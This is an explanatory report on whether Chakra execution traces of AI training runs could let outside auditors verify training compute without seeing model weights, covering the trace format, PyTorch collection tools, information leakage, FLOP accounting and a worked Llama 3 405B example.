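# Sharing workload traces of AI training runs with outside auditors without revealing model weights

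## What is a workload trace, and why would an auditor want one?

An execution trace records which operations a program ran on its hardware, how much data each one handled, and which had to finish before others could start. Training a large AI model spreads the work over hundreds or thousands of chips, so the trace also lists the messages between them. A trace normally leaves out the contents of the data, including the numbers that the model has learned. Hardware engineers use traces to find bottlenecks and plan new machines. Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology started Chakra, the leading open format for traces, and MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf speed benchmarks, now maintains it.

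Auditing is a proposed second use. Chakra's designers built it for hardware design and benchmarking, which causes much of the difficulty in using it for audits. Its appeal is that it lists the work and omits the weights. AI governance researchers would like outsiders to be able to check how much computing power went into a frontier model, and developers do not want to hand over the model to make that possible.

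### One training step

A language model is a long series of calculations with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The architecture is the model's design, including how many layers it has, how wide each layer is and how the parts connect. The training data is the text the model learns from, and the code feeds in that text and adjusts the weights. A developer may guard all four. A thief who copies the weights has something close to the finished model, but one who learns only the architecture still has to pay for the training. MLCommons states that Chakra traces do not expose weights, datasets or proprietary source code. That list does not include architecture, and the sizes of the operations depend directly on it.

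Training repeats a short cycle. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open textbook on training with many chips, divides it into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimisation step. In the forward pass, the model runs a batch of text through its layers to produce predictions. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would change the error. The optimisation step then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Recent models typically process 4 to 60 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per step. By Hugging Face's figures, Llama 1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, which comes to about 350,000 steps.

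Most of those steps are very similar, because the same operations run on arrays of the same size and only the numbers change. A trace of one step therefore describes a large part of a run, but not all of it. Hugging Face notes that the first step uses memory differently from later ones, and that teams usually lengthen the text sequences towards the end of training.

Within a step, the unit of work is the operator, a single computation such as a matrix multiplication. Operators read and write tensors, which are arrays of numbers, and a tensor's shape is its length along each dimension. General matrix multiplications, or GEMMs, account for most of the arithmetic in a language model. Arithmetic is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Multiplying a matrix of N rows and P columns by one of P rows and M columns takes about 2NPM FLOP,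 since each of the N × M results needs P multiplications and nearly as many additions. *MLCommons Chakra* (Sridharan, Badea and colleagues, 2026) includes a small sample trace with a GEMM of 256 × 1,024 by 1,024 × 256, for which the formula gives about 134 million FLOP. Auditing compute from traces is possible because this calculation requires only the shapes of the matrices, not the numbers in them.

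The backward pass takes more computation than the forward pass. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows that each multiplication in the forward pass requires two of the same size in the backward pass, one to find the gradient of the weights and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives the same two-to-one ratio for every layer but the first when batches are large. Adding the two passes together gives the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per weight per token.

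### Four ways of splitting the job

A large model in training does not fit on a single chip. Hugging Face puts the memory for the weights, gradients and optimiser data of a 70-billion-parameter model at 1,120 gigabytes. An NVIDIA H100, a common training chip, has 80 gigabytes, so this data would fill fourteen of them and leave no room for intermediate results. The training job therefore consists of many processes, normally one per chip, each called a rank after the number that identifies it. Ranks exchange data through collectives, which are communication operations that a whole set of ranks (a process group) carries out together. In an AllReduce, for example, every rank contributes a tensor and receives the sum of all the contributions.

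Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* lists four main ways to divide the work: data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism. One job in the 2026 Chakra paper combines three of them to run a GPT model with 43 billion parameters and 48 layers on 32 H100 chips.

The 32 chips hold two complete copies of the model, each spread across 16 chips, an arrangement called data parallelism. Each copy processes a different half of the batch. Before the weights change, an AllReduce combines the gradients so that the copies stay identical.

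Within each copy of the model, pipeline parallelism divides the layers among groups of chips. With four equal stages, each group handles twelve layers and passes its results to the next group. The traffic between groups is light. JAX's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* describes it as activations, the intermediate results of a layer, moving over a single hop.

Each pipeline group has four chips, and tensor parallelism divides every layer among them. For example, each chip might hold a quarter of the columns of a weight matrix and multiply the same input by that quarter. The four chips have to combine their partial results in every layer before the model can go on, which puts a heavy load on the network. Hugging Face measured a marked drop in throughput when tensor parallelism went from 8 chips to 16, because the messages then had to leave the fast links inside one server.

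Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains several blocks called experts and a small router sends each token to a few of them, typically two. Mixtral 8×7B has eight experts per layer. In one of the Chakra group's tests, two chips held four experts each. The test ran a finished model, but training can use the same split. When a token on one chip is routed to an expert on the other, its data has to be sent there and the result sent back. This takes two AllToAll operations per layer. An AllToAll is a collective operation in which every rank sends different data to every other rank.

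A job's parallelism layout is the combination of splits it uses. For the 43-billion-parameter model, the factors are 2, 4 and 4, which multiply to 32 ranks. Chakra keeps a separate trace for each chip, so a trace of this job has 32 files, in which each collective is labeled with its process group. An outsider who can see which ranks communicate with each other, and how often, has much of what they need to infer the layout.

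### From spreadsheets to a shared format

The companies that train large models are mostly not the ones that design chips, and chip designers have to know years ahead what work their chips will do. *Chakra* (Sridharan, Heo and colleagues, 2023) describes how vendors used to get this information. Large cloud companies sent some vendors spreadsheets of model parameters under non-disclosure agreements, but the vendors found it hard to reproduce the exact workload from them. Most other vendors, and academics, worked from public benchmarks such as MLPerf and often over-optimised for a few cases.

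Researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech proposed sharing traces instead. A model developer would record its workload and pass the record to the vendor, which would run it through a private simulator of chips not yet built and send back advice on better configurations. Part of the work built on ASTRA-sim, an open-source simulator of distributed AI systems developed by a Georgia Tech research group (Georgia Tech, 2026). MLCommons announced a Chakra working group in July 2023. Meta reported collecting traces from its production servers every day for benchmarking, visualisation and performance work.

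By May 2026 the working group had more than 40 members, including NVIDIA, AMD, Meta and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and PyTorch, a widely used AI programming framework, officially supported trace collection. The format has proved useful to engineers. In one case from the 2026 paper, replaying a trace on real hardware helped a vendor find collective communication operations that could run in parallel, which doubled their performance. The paper groups the uses of a trace into analysis, replay, and simulation or emulation, all of which help engineers build faster machines.

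### What an auditor would ask

An auditor of a training run would want to know how much compute the run used, on how many chips, in what layout, and whether the developer's account is true and complete. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of AI companies, argues that confidence about the use of large amounts of compute helps to rule out systems that no auditor has seen, or at least to limit their size. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that a cloud provider may want to show that nobody is using its chips for an unreported large run. It also insists that any scheme must protect user data and intellectual property.

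Part of this needs no trace. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) concludes that cloud providers can probably verify the compute that a workload consumed with data they already have. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) spells out the sum, which the provider would check against billing records:

compute = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

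Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that a job achieves, and estimates of total compute based on chip count and running time depend heavily on it. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, run for 30 days. They perform about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation and about 7.8 × 10^24 at 30 per cent. With a trace, an auditor can calculate the total without a utilisation figure by adding up the FLOP for each operator. Agreement between the two totals would be stronger evidence than either alone, provided the trace and the provider's records come from independent sources.

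*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which discusses possible agreements between rival states, predicts that checking only aggregates such as total training FLOP will not be enough. Two quite different models can take the same amount of compute to train. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes accounting for compute from classifying workloads (is this AI at all, and is it training or deployment?) and from verifying a model or its data in detail. A trace should help with classification, since training includes a backward pass and ordinary use of a finished model does not. It can do little to verify the data, because a tensor of harmless text and a tensor of dangerous text have the same shape.

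Partial re-running, described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), provides stronger evidence. The operator of a data centre gives the entire transcript of a training run to a second data centre that both sides trust. Checkers there can verify practically every property of the run, including architecture and data, but the developer has to disclose the whole transcript to them. Recordings made at the level of the chip are hard for an outsider to read because, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes, a workload at that level is only a sequence of extremely low-level instructions. Chakra traces list operators at the level of the programming framework, where a matrix multiplication is recognisable as one. They disclose much less than a transcript but give an auditor much more information than a bill.

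### The vendor and the auditor

A vendor wants a representative workload, so it loses little by using a trace from last month's run, or from a generator that imitates real traces, as long as the mix of operations and message sizes is about right. In 2023 Sridharan and colleagues proposed such a generator, a machine-learning model trained on production traces that produces synthetic ones. They were motivated partly by the volume of production traces and partly by secrecy, warning that from shared production traces "it would be possible to reconstruct the original model". This is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, which states that traces do not reveal model details.

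An auditor needs evidence about one particular run, on particular chips in particular weeks, and even a realistic synthetic trace cannot provide it. The Chakra trace format also supports traces of runs that have not happened, because designers need them to study future machines, so a well-formed Chakra file is not evidence that a run took place.

The developer's incentives also change when it shares a trace with an auditor instead of a chip supplier. A company that misleads its supplier can expect hardware that suits it badly, but one that is training an undeclared model gains by misleading an auditor. Developers and vendors never had to guard against that when they exchanged traces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates checking whether a declared workload is described accurately from checking whether there are undeclared workloads. A perfect trace of the declared run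 completes only the first check.

Meta's engineers wrote that running all their production traces was neither feasible nor efficient, and that they needed a representative subset. An auditor would probably have to sample too, because there is one trace per chip and, for very large workloads, traces can be several gigabytes. But a sample the developer picks is weak evidence. The auditor would have to choose which chips and moments to sample, and would need an independent count of both to choose from.

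We found no public case of a frontier developer giving execution traces of a training run to a safety auditor or a regulator. The traces that Sridharan and colleagues released with their 2026 paper come from published architectures such as GPT-3, Llama 3 and Mixtral, run on at most 128 chips. Outsiders therefore have no frontier-scale traces to try the method on.

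## What does a trace record, and how is it collected?

The traces released so far are small, but a trace of a frontier run would use the same format. In their 2026 paper, Sridharan and colleagues define a Chakra trace as a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. Each node is one operation, and an arrow between two nodes means that the second had to wait for the first. The format's formal definition, called the schema, lists the fields a node can have. The fields a developer fills in determine what an auditor can learn from the trace and what the developer reveals by sharing it.

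### The fields of a node

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| id | A number that identifies the node within its trace |
| name | A readable name for the operation |
| type | Compute, memory or communication |
| control dependencies | The ids of nodes that had to come first because of the order of calls in the program |
| data dependencies | The ids of nodes whose results this node uses |
| start time and duration | Times in microseconds, both optional |
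| inputs and outputs | Values, shapes and data types |
| attributes | Any further labelled information |

The designers wanted a small core that companies could extend. The first version, which Sridharan and colleagues published in 2023, had only an id, a name, a type, a list of parent nodes and the free attributes, so timings and sizes all had to go into attributes. The current version has separate fields for timings and sizes but still lets the developer choose much of what to record. Sridharan and colleagues write that compute nodes "may expose different levels of details according to proprietary needs". The paper is also inconsistent about duration, which is marked optional in its table of fields but described as essential for compute nodes in its text. Two valid traces of the same run could therefore differ greatly in their value to an auditor, so an audit agreement would have to list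 the fields it requires.

A communication node has four extra fields. The first is the type of operation: AllReduce, AllGather, ReduceScatter, Broadcast, AllToAll, point-to-point or barrier. In an AllGather, every rank contributes one piece of a tensor and receives the whole. A ReduceScatter adds up the contributions and leaves each rank with one piece of the sum. A barrier moves no data and holds each rank until the others arrive. The other three fields are a number for the process group, an optional tag that distinguishes simultaneous operations, and the ids of the tensors involved.

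Each tensor has its own record, which gives its id, shape, data type (such as 16-bit floating point), size in bytes and stride, which is the distance in memory between neighbouring elements along each dimension. The tensor record also points to a storage record, which describes a block of physical memory by its id, its size and the device that holds it. The schema separates tensors from storage because two tensors can occupy the same block under different shapes, as a matrix and its transpose often do. An auditor measuring total memory use can avoid counting shared blocks twice by adding up the sizes in the storage records instead of the tensor records.

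### A two-operation example

The sample trace in the 2026 paper has a few CPU functions, two of which launch kernels (programs that run on the GPU). One kernel is the GEMM, which multiplies a 256 × 1,024 matrix by a 1,024 × 256 matrix. The other is an AllReduce of 128 MB over ranks 0 to 7.

The sample does not give a data type, but training commonly uses 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. At that precision, each input matrix, with 262,144 elements, takes up 512 kilobytes, and the result, with 256 × 256 = 65,536 elements, takes up 128 kilobytes. The AllReduce is 1,024 times larger than the result. That is exactly the ratio of a megabyte to a kilobyte, so the label may have the wrong unit. The AllReduce may also combine many results, or the sample may be only a sketch. A full trace would show which explanation is right, because the AllReduce node lists the ids of its tensors, and the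 sizes in those tensor records should add up to the size of the message. An auditor can run this check on every communication node without asking the developer anything.

The sample lists the eight ranks in the group, whereas the schema stores the group as a single number. An auditor who sees that an AllReduce ran in group 5 also needs the group's member list to know how many chips took part. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.profiler.profiler* shows that when recording starts in a distributed job, PyTorch writes the configuration of all process groups, including their members, into the trace as a special node. If a developer removed that node, the communication records would be much harder to interpret.

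### Recording a run in PyTorch

During training, the CPU runs the program and places work in queues for the GPU, called streams, usually without waiting for the results. The GPU works through these queues at its own pace, so PyTorch needs two recording tools, one for each processor.

The execution graph observer records the CPU, or host, side of a training run. *PyTorch Execution Trace Observer Internals* (Heo, 2025) explains that the observer registers two callbacks, which are functions that PyTorch runs automatically. One records an operator's name and inputs when it starts, and the other records its outputs when it finishes. To track which operator called which, the observer keeps a stack of the operators in progress on each thread. When a new operator starts, the one at the top of the stack becomes its parent.

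PyTorch runs the backward pass on a separate thread, where the stack holds no link to the forward pass. The observer therefore adds the id of the matching parent on the forward thread, along with a sequence number that pairs each backward operator with its forward counterpart. Engineers need this pairing to follow the program across threads. It also helps an auditor identify the job as training, because it directly marks the backward pass.

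Kineto, PyTorch's profiling library, records when each GPU kernel started, how long it ran and in which stream. According to PyTorch's *automated trace collection*, Kineto gets this information on NVIDIA hardware from CUPTI, a library that NVIDIA supplies. The timings in a trace of an NVIDIA GPU therefore depend on NVIDIA's software as well as the developer's.

According to Heo's tutorial *Chakra: AI Workload Twin for Benchmarking and Co-design*, the host trace records shapes and dependencies but not durations or GPU kernels, while the Kineto trace records durations and kernels but not explicit dependencies. An auditor could add up FLOP from the host trace alone, but would need both traces to compare that total with the time the chips spent on the arithmetic.

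A program called the linker merges the two files after the run. It first matches the events in one file to those in the other. The tutorial's version sorted the Kineto events by time and the host events by id, then matched them by name and pattern. The Chakra group has since contributed a change to PyTorch that gives both files common identifiers. PyTorch can also start and stop the two tools together, so they cover the same part of the run.

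The linker then rebuilds three kinds of dependency:

- A control dependency exists when one operation calls or launches another. In the sample, the CPU function that launches the GEMM must come before the GEMM itself.
- A data dependency exists when an operation uses another's output. The linker finds these by matching the identifiers of tensors and memory buffers, for instance where an AllReduce sends the result of a multiplication.
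- A synchronisation dependency exists where the program deliberately waits. CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, has one command that stops the CPU until all work on the GPU is done, and another that makes one stream wait for an event in a second stream.

The linker infers some of these arrows. According to the tutorial, its evidence includes Kineto's own links from CPU operations to GPU operations, the order of work within a stream, and whether one operation's time span lies inside another's. A finished trace therefore contains both measured and inferred information, and an auditor who doubted a dependency would need the two original files to check it.

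In the last step, the converter checks the merged graph and writes it out in the Chakra format, either as a compact binary file or as JSON, a human-readable text format. It tries to order the nodes so that each comes after everything it depends on. This is impossible if the graph contains a cycle, such as operation A waiting for B while B waits for A, which no real execution could have produced. The converter also deletes duplicate and contradictory arrows and checks that the process groups of communication nodes are consistent. These checks cover only the structure of the file, so a carefully invented trace could pass them.

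Converting a trace from Kineto to Chakra also removes idle time. When Sridharan and colleagues compared Chakra traces with the Kineto originals, the times for computation and for exposed communication (communication that does not overlap with computation) matched closely, but the Chakra traces left out the idle time between operations because hardware designers do not need it. Cloud providers charge for idle chips, so an auditor who compares a trace with billing records has to know how long the chips were idle. The auditor could work this out from the start times, if the developer includes them, or from the Kineto file.

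Compiling a model can also make its trace harder to interpret. The Chakra group designed its collection tools mainly for eager mode, in which PyTorch runs each operator as soon as the program reaches it. A compiler can instead fuse several operators into a single kernel, which runs faster but no longer corresponds to one recognisable step. Sridharan and colleagues' conference slides list support for fused kernels as future work on inference traces. Training runs can use compilers too, and an auditor might then find fewer operations in the trace and have more trouble identifying them.

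### Traces of runs that have not happened

A trace recorded this way is a post-execution trace. It describes one job on one system, with that system's parallelism layout and optimisations built in. A pre-execution trace comes from a description of the model, before anyone has run the model on a particular machine.

Several tools produce pre-execution traces. Flint extracts the graph from PyTorch's compiler and converts it to the Chakra format. STAGE builds traces from symbolic descriptions of tensors, so engineers can generate traces for very large or hypothetical models. LayerDAG uses generative AI to produce traces that perform like real ones while hiding the original design.

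A trace generated without running the model can be very close to a real recording. Constantin and Mihailescu, in *Predictive Performance Modeling and Synthetic Workload Generation*, present a generator that does this by reading a model's PyTorch code layer by layer and writing a Chakra trace for each rank. They compared its output with real traces by tree edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one graph into another, and the distance was zero for all 180 pairs. That measure covers the operations, their names and the connections between them, but not how long they took. The validation covered only two layouts, both forms of data parallelism, on hardware far smaller than a frontier cluster.

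Durations were harder to predict. A companion model from the same project estimates how long each operation will take when a job moves to more machines. Its average error was between 9.2 and 11.4 per cent across the experiments, and reached 26 to 31 per cent for the worst individual operations.

For those two layouts, anyone with the model's code can produce the right graph without doing the run. This weakens the graph as evidence that a run took place, but it also means that an auditor with the code could generate the expected graph and compare it with a submitted trace. However, the code contains the architecture, which many developers would want to withhold.

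### Size, sampling and overhead

The library that Sridharan and colleagues released gives operation counts per GPU. For a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on 32 GPUs, each GPU performed 36,960 GEMMs, 6,144 attention operations, 24,640 element-by-element operations and 88,573 other computations. It also took part in 18,528 AllGathers, 12,320 ReduceScatters and 130 AllReduces. The total is about 187,000 operations per GPU, and about a fifth are GEMMs. Across the language models in the library, the total ranges from about 14,000 to 265,000 per GPU.

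The paper is inconsistent about the period these counts cover. Its table of counts lists the period as one epoch, which normally means a full pass through the training data. A chart of memory use in several of the same runs lists it as one training step, which is far more plausible for counts of this size. An auditor who assumed the wrong period would misjudge the compute of the whole run by a factor of thousands, so a submitted trace has to state which steps it covers.

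The multi-gigabyte files add up quickly across chips and steps. If a trace of one step took up 1 gigabyte per chip, a run on 10,000 chips would produce 10 terabytes per step, or 3.5 million terabytes over 350,000 steps, roughly the length of the Llama 1 run. The Chakra group plans to add lossless compression and indexes that let a user load part of a file, but neither would make it practical to keep a full trace of every step.

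Recording only a sample of training steps is already normal practice. PyTorch's profiler accepts a schedule that sets how many steps to skip, warm up on and record, and how often to repeat the cycle. The Chakra tutorial uses ten warm-up steps followed by one recorded step. Without a schedule, the profiler records continuously. According to PyTorch, a tool called Dynolog can trace thousands of servers with a single command, without any change to the user's training code. An auditor could therefore choose when to request a trace, and the developer would have little technical reason to refuse.

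We found no published measurement of how much tracing slows a large training run. Sridharan and colleagues describe the overhead of collection as low but give no figure. According to PyTorch's documentation, recording shapes and source locations in the profiler adds overhead. While it records shapes, the profiler keeps tensors that the program would otherwise release, which can prevent some optimisations and cause extra copying.

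The missing figure for slowdown hardly matters for occasional samples. If the developer traced one step in every thousand and tracing doubled the length of that step, the whole run would take 0.1 per cent longer. The figure matters more for continuous tracing, where even a 5 per cent slowdown would add 360,000 chip-hours to a 30-day run on 10,000 chips.

Linking and converting the sample traces that accompany the 2026 paper took about two hours on a machine without a GPU. This work happens after the run, so it does not delay training, but it has to be done for every chip and step in the sample. Chakra's *User Guide* gives separate commands for linking and conversion, so an auditor could run both steps on the original files instead of relying on the developer's conversion. The developer would then have to share those files, which are more detailed than the converted traces.

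### Why the weights are missing, and where values can get in

A trace normally leaves out the weights because it describes tensors without copying their contents. Suppose the second matrix in the sample holds 262,144 weights. Its tensor record gives only an id, the shape 1,024 × 256, a stride, a data type, a size in bytes and a location in memory. These fields would be the same whatever values the weights had, so nobody can recover the weights from them, though the shapes may reveal something about the architecture.

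This protection comes from the collection tools, as the format itself allows a trace to contain weights. In the 2023 schema, an attribute can be a list of floating-point numbers of any length, so it could hold a weight matrix with its rows laid end to end. PyTorch's profiler also lets users add their own text to its output file. A developer would have to put weights into a trace deliberately by either route, so the risk of accidental disclosure is small. A simple scan for long lists of numbers before sharing would reduce it further.

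Other information gets into a trace more easily, some of it without anyone choosing to record it. The table shows the defaults in PyTorch 2.5, which Sridharan and colleagues used for their published traces.

| Information | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|
| Execution trace | No; the developer has to supply an observer |
| Operator names, inputs, outputs and shapes | Yes, once the observer is running |
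| Members of each process group | Yes, in distributed jobs |
| Copies of generated kernel code | Yes, when the observer closes |
| Shapes in the Kineto profile | No |
| Source file and line number of each operation | No |
| Names of the model's modules | No; available only for some models |
| Memory allocations | No |
| FLOP estimates | No |

The input and output fields matter most. For a tensor, they hold an identifier, a shape and a data type, but for any other argument, Heo notes, the observer stores the actual value. The trace would therefore include any scaling factor or dropout rate (the share of intermediate results that training discards at random) that an operator takes, and it might include the learning rate, which sets how far each step adjusts the weights. None of these is a weight, but together they form part of the training recipe, which developers may regard as a trade secret.

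The free attributes can hold a kernel's name, launch settings and arguments. Sridharan and colleagues include them as an option for users who want to re-execute a trace completely. An auditor who only wants to calculate compute does not need them if the trace has the shapes.

Traces of finished models in use can also reveal something about the data. For a mixture-of-experts model, the Chakra group adds a list to each routing operation showing how many tokens went to each expert. The paper's example for eight experts is [1, 2, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4]. These counts depend on the text the model received and on its router's learned weights, so they reveal a little about both. During training, the software the group used pads or drops tokens to keep the load on the experts balanced, so an audit limited to training would have little use for the counts and could exclude them.

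The accuracy checker in the Chakra replay tool comes closest to exposing the model's own numbers. It runs the same collective operation on different kinds of chip and compares the results. Replay normally protects the original contents of tensors by filling them with random data wherever it can. Random data would not show how a particular model's numbers behave, so the checker uses the model's own input tensors. In data-parallel training these would often be gradients, which are computed directly from the weights and the training data. A developer who uses the checker needs to keep its inputs separate from anything that goes to an auditor.

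The generated kernel code is easier to overlook. When PyTorch's compiler fuses operators, it writes new kernels in a language called Triton, based on the model's own code. When the observer closes, PyTorch copies the generated files into a folder beside the trace. Anyone who sends an auditor the whole output directory would therefore send this code too. MLCommons states that Chakra traces do not expose proprietary source code, which may well be true of the trace file itself.

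## How can an auditor calculate training compute from a trace?

An auditor calculates training compute from the sizes of the arrays, the kind of each operation and the number of times the job repeated it. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to decide what to include in the total and to extrapolate from the steps the auditor has seen to the rest of the run.

### From one operator to a whole run

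Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix (a GEMM) takes 2mkn FLOP, or 134,217,728 FLOP for the GEMM in the Chakra sample trace. The formula counts one addition too many for each element of the result, which raises that figure by only 0.05 per cent.

An auditor can't count the operations without the shapes or equivalent information. For a plain GEMM, the number of elements in each tensor is enough. If the inputs have a = mk and b = kn elements and the result has c = mn, then abc = (mkn)², so the GEMM takes 2√(abc) operations. In the sample, a and b are 262,144 and c is 65,536, which again gives 134,217,728 operations. If the trace lists sizes in bytes, the auditor also needs the data type to convert them to element counts. The three element counts also determine m, k and n, so a developer who replaces shapes with sizes hides very little.

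If the developer removes both, the trace may still list the number of operations in each compute node, in an optional field that Sridharan and colleagues provide. An auditor could add up those numbers, but the total would rest on the developer's own claims.

The total for a run is a triple sum:

training compute = sum over steps, ranks and operators of the FLOP of each operator

An auditor can add up the compute from every chip's trace without counting anything twice, because under tensor parallelism each trace records only its chip's share of a multiplication, and under data parallelism each copy of the model processes different text.

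The GPT-3 job described earlier is a good test of this bookkeeping. Each of its 32 chips ran 36,960 GEMMs and 6,144 attention operations. Man, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs*, report the same totals for what is evidently the same job, with a batch of 32 sequences. GPT-3 has 96 layers with four weight multiplications each. The backward pass needs two more for every forward one, which makes 12 per layer for each sequence, or 12 × 96 × 32 = 36,864. The final matrix, which turns the last layer's result into predictions, adds 3 × 32 = 96, bringing the count to the published 36,960. One forward and one backward attention operation per layer for each sequence gives 2 × 96 × 32 = 6,144, which also matches.

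This accounts for every GEMM in that trace. The counts also show that the trace covers one training step of 32 sequences rather than a full pass through a dataset. Another table in the paper by Man and colleagues lists a batch size of 128 for this job, which does not fit the counts.

### Attention, fused kernels and experts

Attention is the part of a layer that compares each token with others in the sequence and mixes in information from the relevant ones. It involves two multiplications that use no weights. The first multiplies vectors called queries by vectors called keys to produce a score for each pair of tokens, and the second uses the scores to average a set of vectors called values. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast language models can generate text, gives a formula for each operator in Llama 3. Each of the two multiplications takes 2BHSTE FLOP, where B is the number of sequences,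 H is the number of attention heads, E is the width of each head, S is the number of tokens to process and T is the number of tokens to compare them with. In training, S and T both equal the sequence length, so the compute for these multiplications grows with the square of that length.

Most training software now does both multiplications in one fused kernel, which never writes out the table of scores. The trace then has a single attention node instead of two GEMMs. An auditor can recognise this node by name, read the dimensions from the shapes of the queries, keys and values, and apply the formula.

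The result needs two corrections. Language models normally use causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a kernel that skips the unused half of the attention scores performs about half the operations. A kernel that doesn't store the scores must also recompute them in the backward pass, which then takes five matrix multiplications instead of four. The causal setting is an argument of the operator, so if the developer strips out all arguments, the auditor will not know whether to halve the attention count.

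Fusing small operations together hardly affects the calculation. In the GPT-3 job, Man and colleagues measured 3,719 milliseconds of GEMMs, 444 of attention, 165 of element-by-element operations and 164 of everything else. GEMMs and attention took 93 per cent of the computing time. Their share of the FLOP is even higher, because element-by-element operations do little arithmetic on each number they fetch.

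A GEMM hidden inside a compiled kernel with an uninformative name is a bigger problem. The auditor can at least set an upper limit on its compute by multiplying the kernel's duration by the chip's peak rate, but that limit can be loose. If unidentified kernels take 5 per cent of the time on a job with 40 per cent utilisation, they could account for as much as 12.5 per cent of the total compute. The auditor could ask the developer to repeat a step with the compiler switched off and trace it again.

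In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the weights, so the usual shortcut is to apply the 6-FLOP rule to those active weights. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does this for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion weights but only 13 billion active per token. For 17 trillion training tokens, this gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion weights would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, an overestimate by a factor of about 31.

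With a trace, the auditor does not have to make this choice, because each expert's GEMM has one row for every token it received. Some software handles several experts in one grouped kernel and passes the number of tokens per expert as a tensor, whose values the trace does not record. If the experts are all the same size, the auditor does not need those values, because the amount of compute depends only on the total number of rows, which is visible in the shape of the input. Where the software pads the experts' inputs to equal length, the padding counts as work the chips did, although it contributed nothing to the model.

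### A worked example: Llama 3 405B

Meta published enough about its largest Llama 3 model for anyone to calculate its training compute. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 126 layers, a width of 16,384, a feed-forward width of 53,248 and 128 attention heads, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Each head is therefore 16,384 / 128 = 128 wide. The keys and values use only 8 heads, so their matrices have a width of 8 × 128 = 1,024. The feed-forward part of each layer has three matrices of equal size.

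| Part of the model | Matrix size | Number of matrices | Weights (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 16,384 × 16,384 | 126 | 33.8 |
| Keys | 16,384 × 1,024 | 126 | 2.1 |
| Values | 16,384 × 1,024 | 126 | 2.1 |
| Attention output | 16,384 × 16,384 | 126 | 33.8 |
| Feed-forward | 16,384 × 53,248 | 378 | 329.8 |
| Final output | 16,384 × 128,000 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Total | | | 403.7 |

The model's input table holds another 2.1 billion weights, which brings the total to roughly the advertised 405 billion. The software looks up rows in that table instead of multiplying by it, so the table adds almost nothing to the compute count.

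At 6 FLOP per weight, a token costs 2.42 × 10^12 FLOP, and 15.6 trillion tokens cost 3.78 × 10^25.

A trace would record the same work in smaller pieces, because Meta split each layer over eight chips. Each chip would hold a 16,384 × 6,656 slice of a feed-forward matrix. For one sequence of 8,192 tokens, the forward GEMM on each chip takes 2 × 8,192 × 16,384 × 6,656, or about 1.8 × 10^12, FLOP.

Multiplying one chip's count by the number of chips can give the wrong total, because pipeline stages can hold different numbers of layers. Meta used 16 stages and removed one layer each from the first and last to balance the load, so those two have 7 layers and the others have 8. An auditor who scaled up from a first-stage chip would underestimate the matrix work by about 12 per cent, while one who used a middle-stage chip would overestimate it by about 1 per cent.

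Causal attention at 8,192 tokens adds about 1.0 × 10^11 FLOP per token over both passes, which is 4.2 per cent of the matrix work and raises the total to 3.94 × 10^25. Meta's published figure is 3.8 × 10^25, so Meta probably used the 6-FLOP rule and left attention out. Attention may also have added less than 4.2 per cent, because Meta used a mask that stops tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence. A kernel can skip those pairs, but how much compute this saves depends on the lengths of the documents, which the shapes do not show.

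NVIDIA's benchmarking instructions give 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP per sequence for the same model. For 8,192 tokens, the calculation above gives 1.98 × 10^16 without attention, 2.07 × 10^16 with causal attention and 2.15 × 10^16 with the full square of attention scores. NVIDIA seems to have counted the full square. For this model and sequence length, the highest of the three calculated figures is 9 per cent above the lowest, although each is correct under its own convention. An audit agreement would therefore have to specify in advance how to count attention.

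### From sampled steps to the whole run

The Llama calculation used a published token total. An auditor working from traces knows the compute used in only a few steps, and has to multiply the compute for each kind of step by the number of steps of that kind.

Meta changed the batch size twice during the main part of the run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the token counts at which these changes happened, so an auditor can calculate the number of steps.

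| Tokens per step | Part of the run | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | First 252 million tokens | 63 |
| 8 million | Up to 2.87 trillion tokens | 359,000 |
| 16 million | Up to 15.6 trillion tokens | 796,000 |

The total is about 1.15 million steps, close to the 1.2 million in Meta's learning-rate schedule. An auditor who multiplied the compute for one traced step by 1.15 million would get the wrong total, even if the trace were genuine. Using a step from the phase with 8-million-token batches would count only 59 per cent of the tokens, while using one from the 16-million phase would count 118 per cent.

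Compute also depends on sequence length. Meta finished pre-training with about 800 billion tokens of long-context training, raising the length in six stages from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. At the longest setting, causal attention takes 67 per cent as much compute as the matrix work, so a step with the same 16 million tokens needs about 1.6 times as much compute as at 8,192. The paper describes this stage as following the 15.6 trillion tokens. If so, it added 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP of matrix work and at most 1.3 × 10^24 of attention, together up to 9 per cent of the 3.78 × 10^25.

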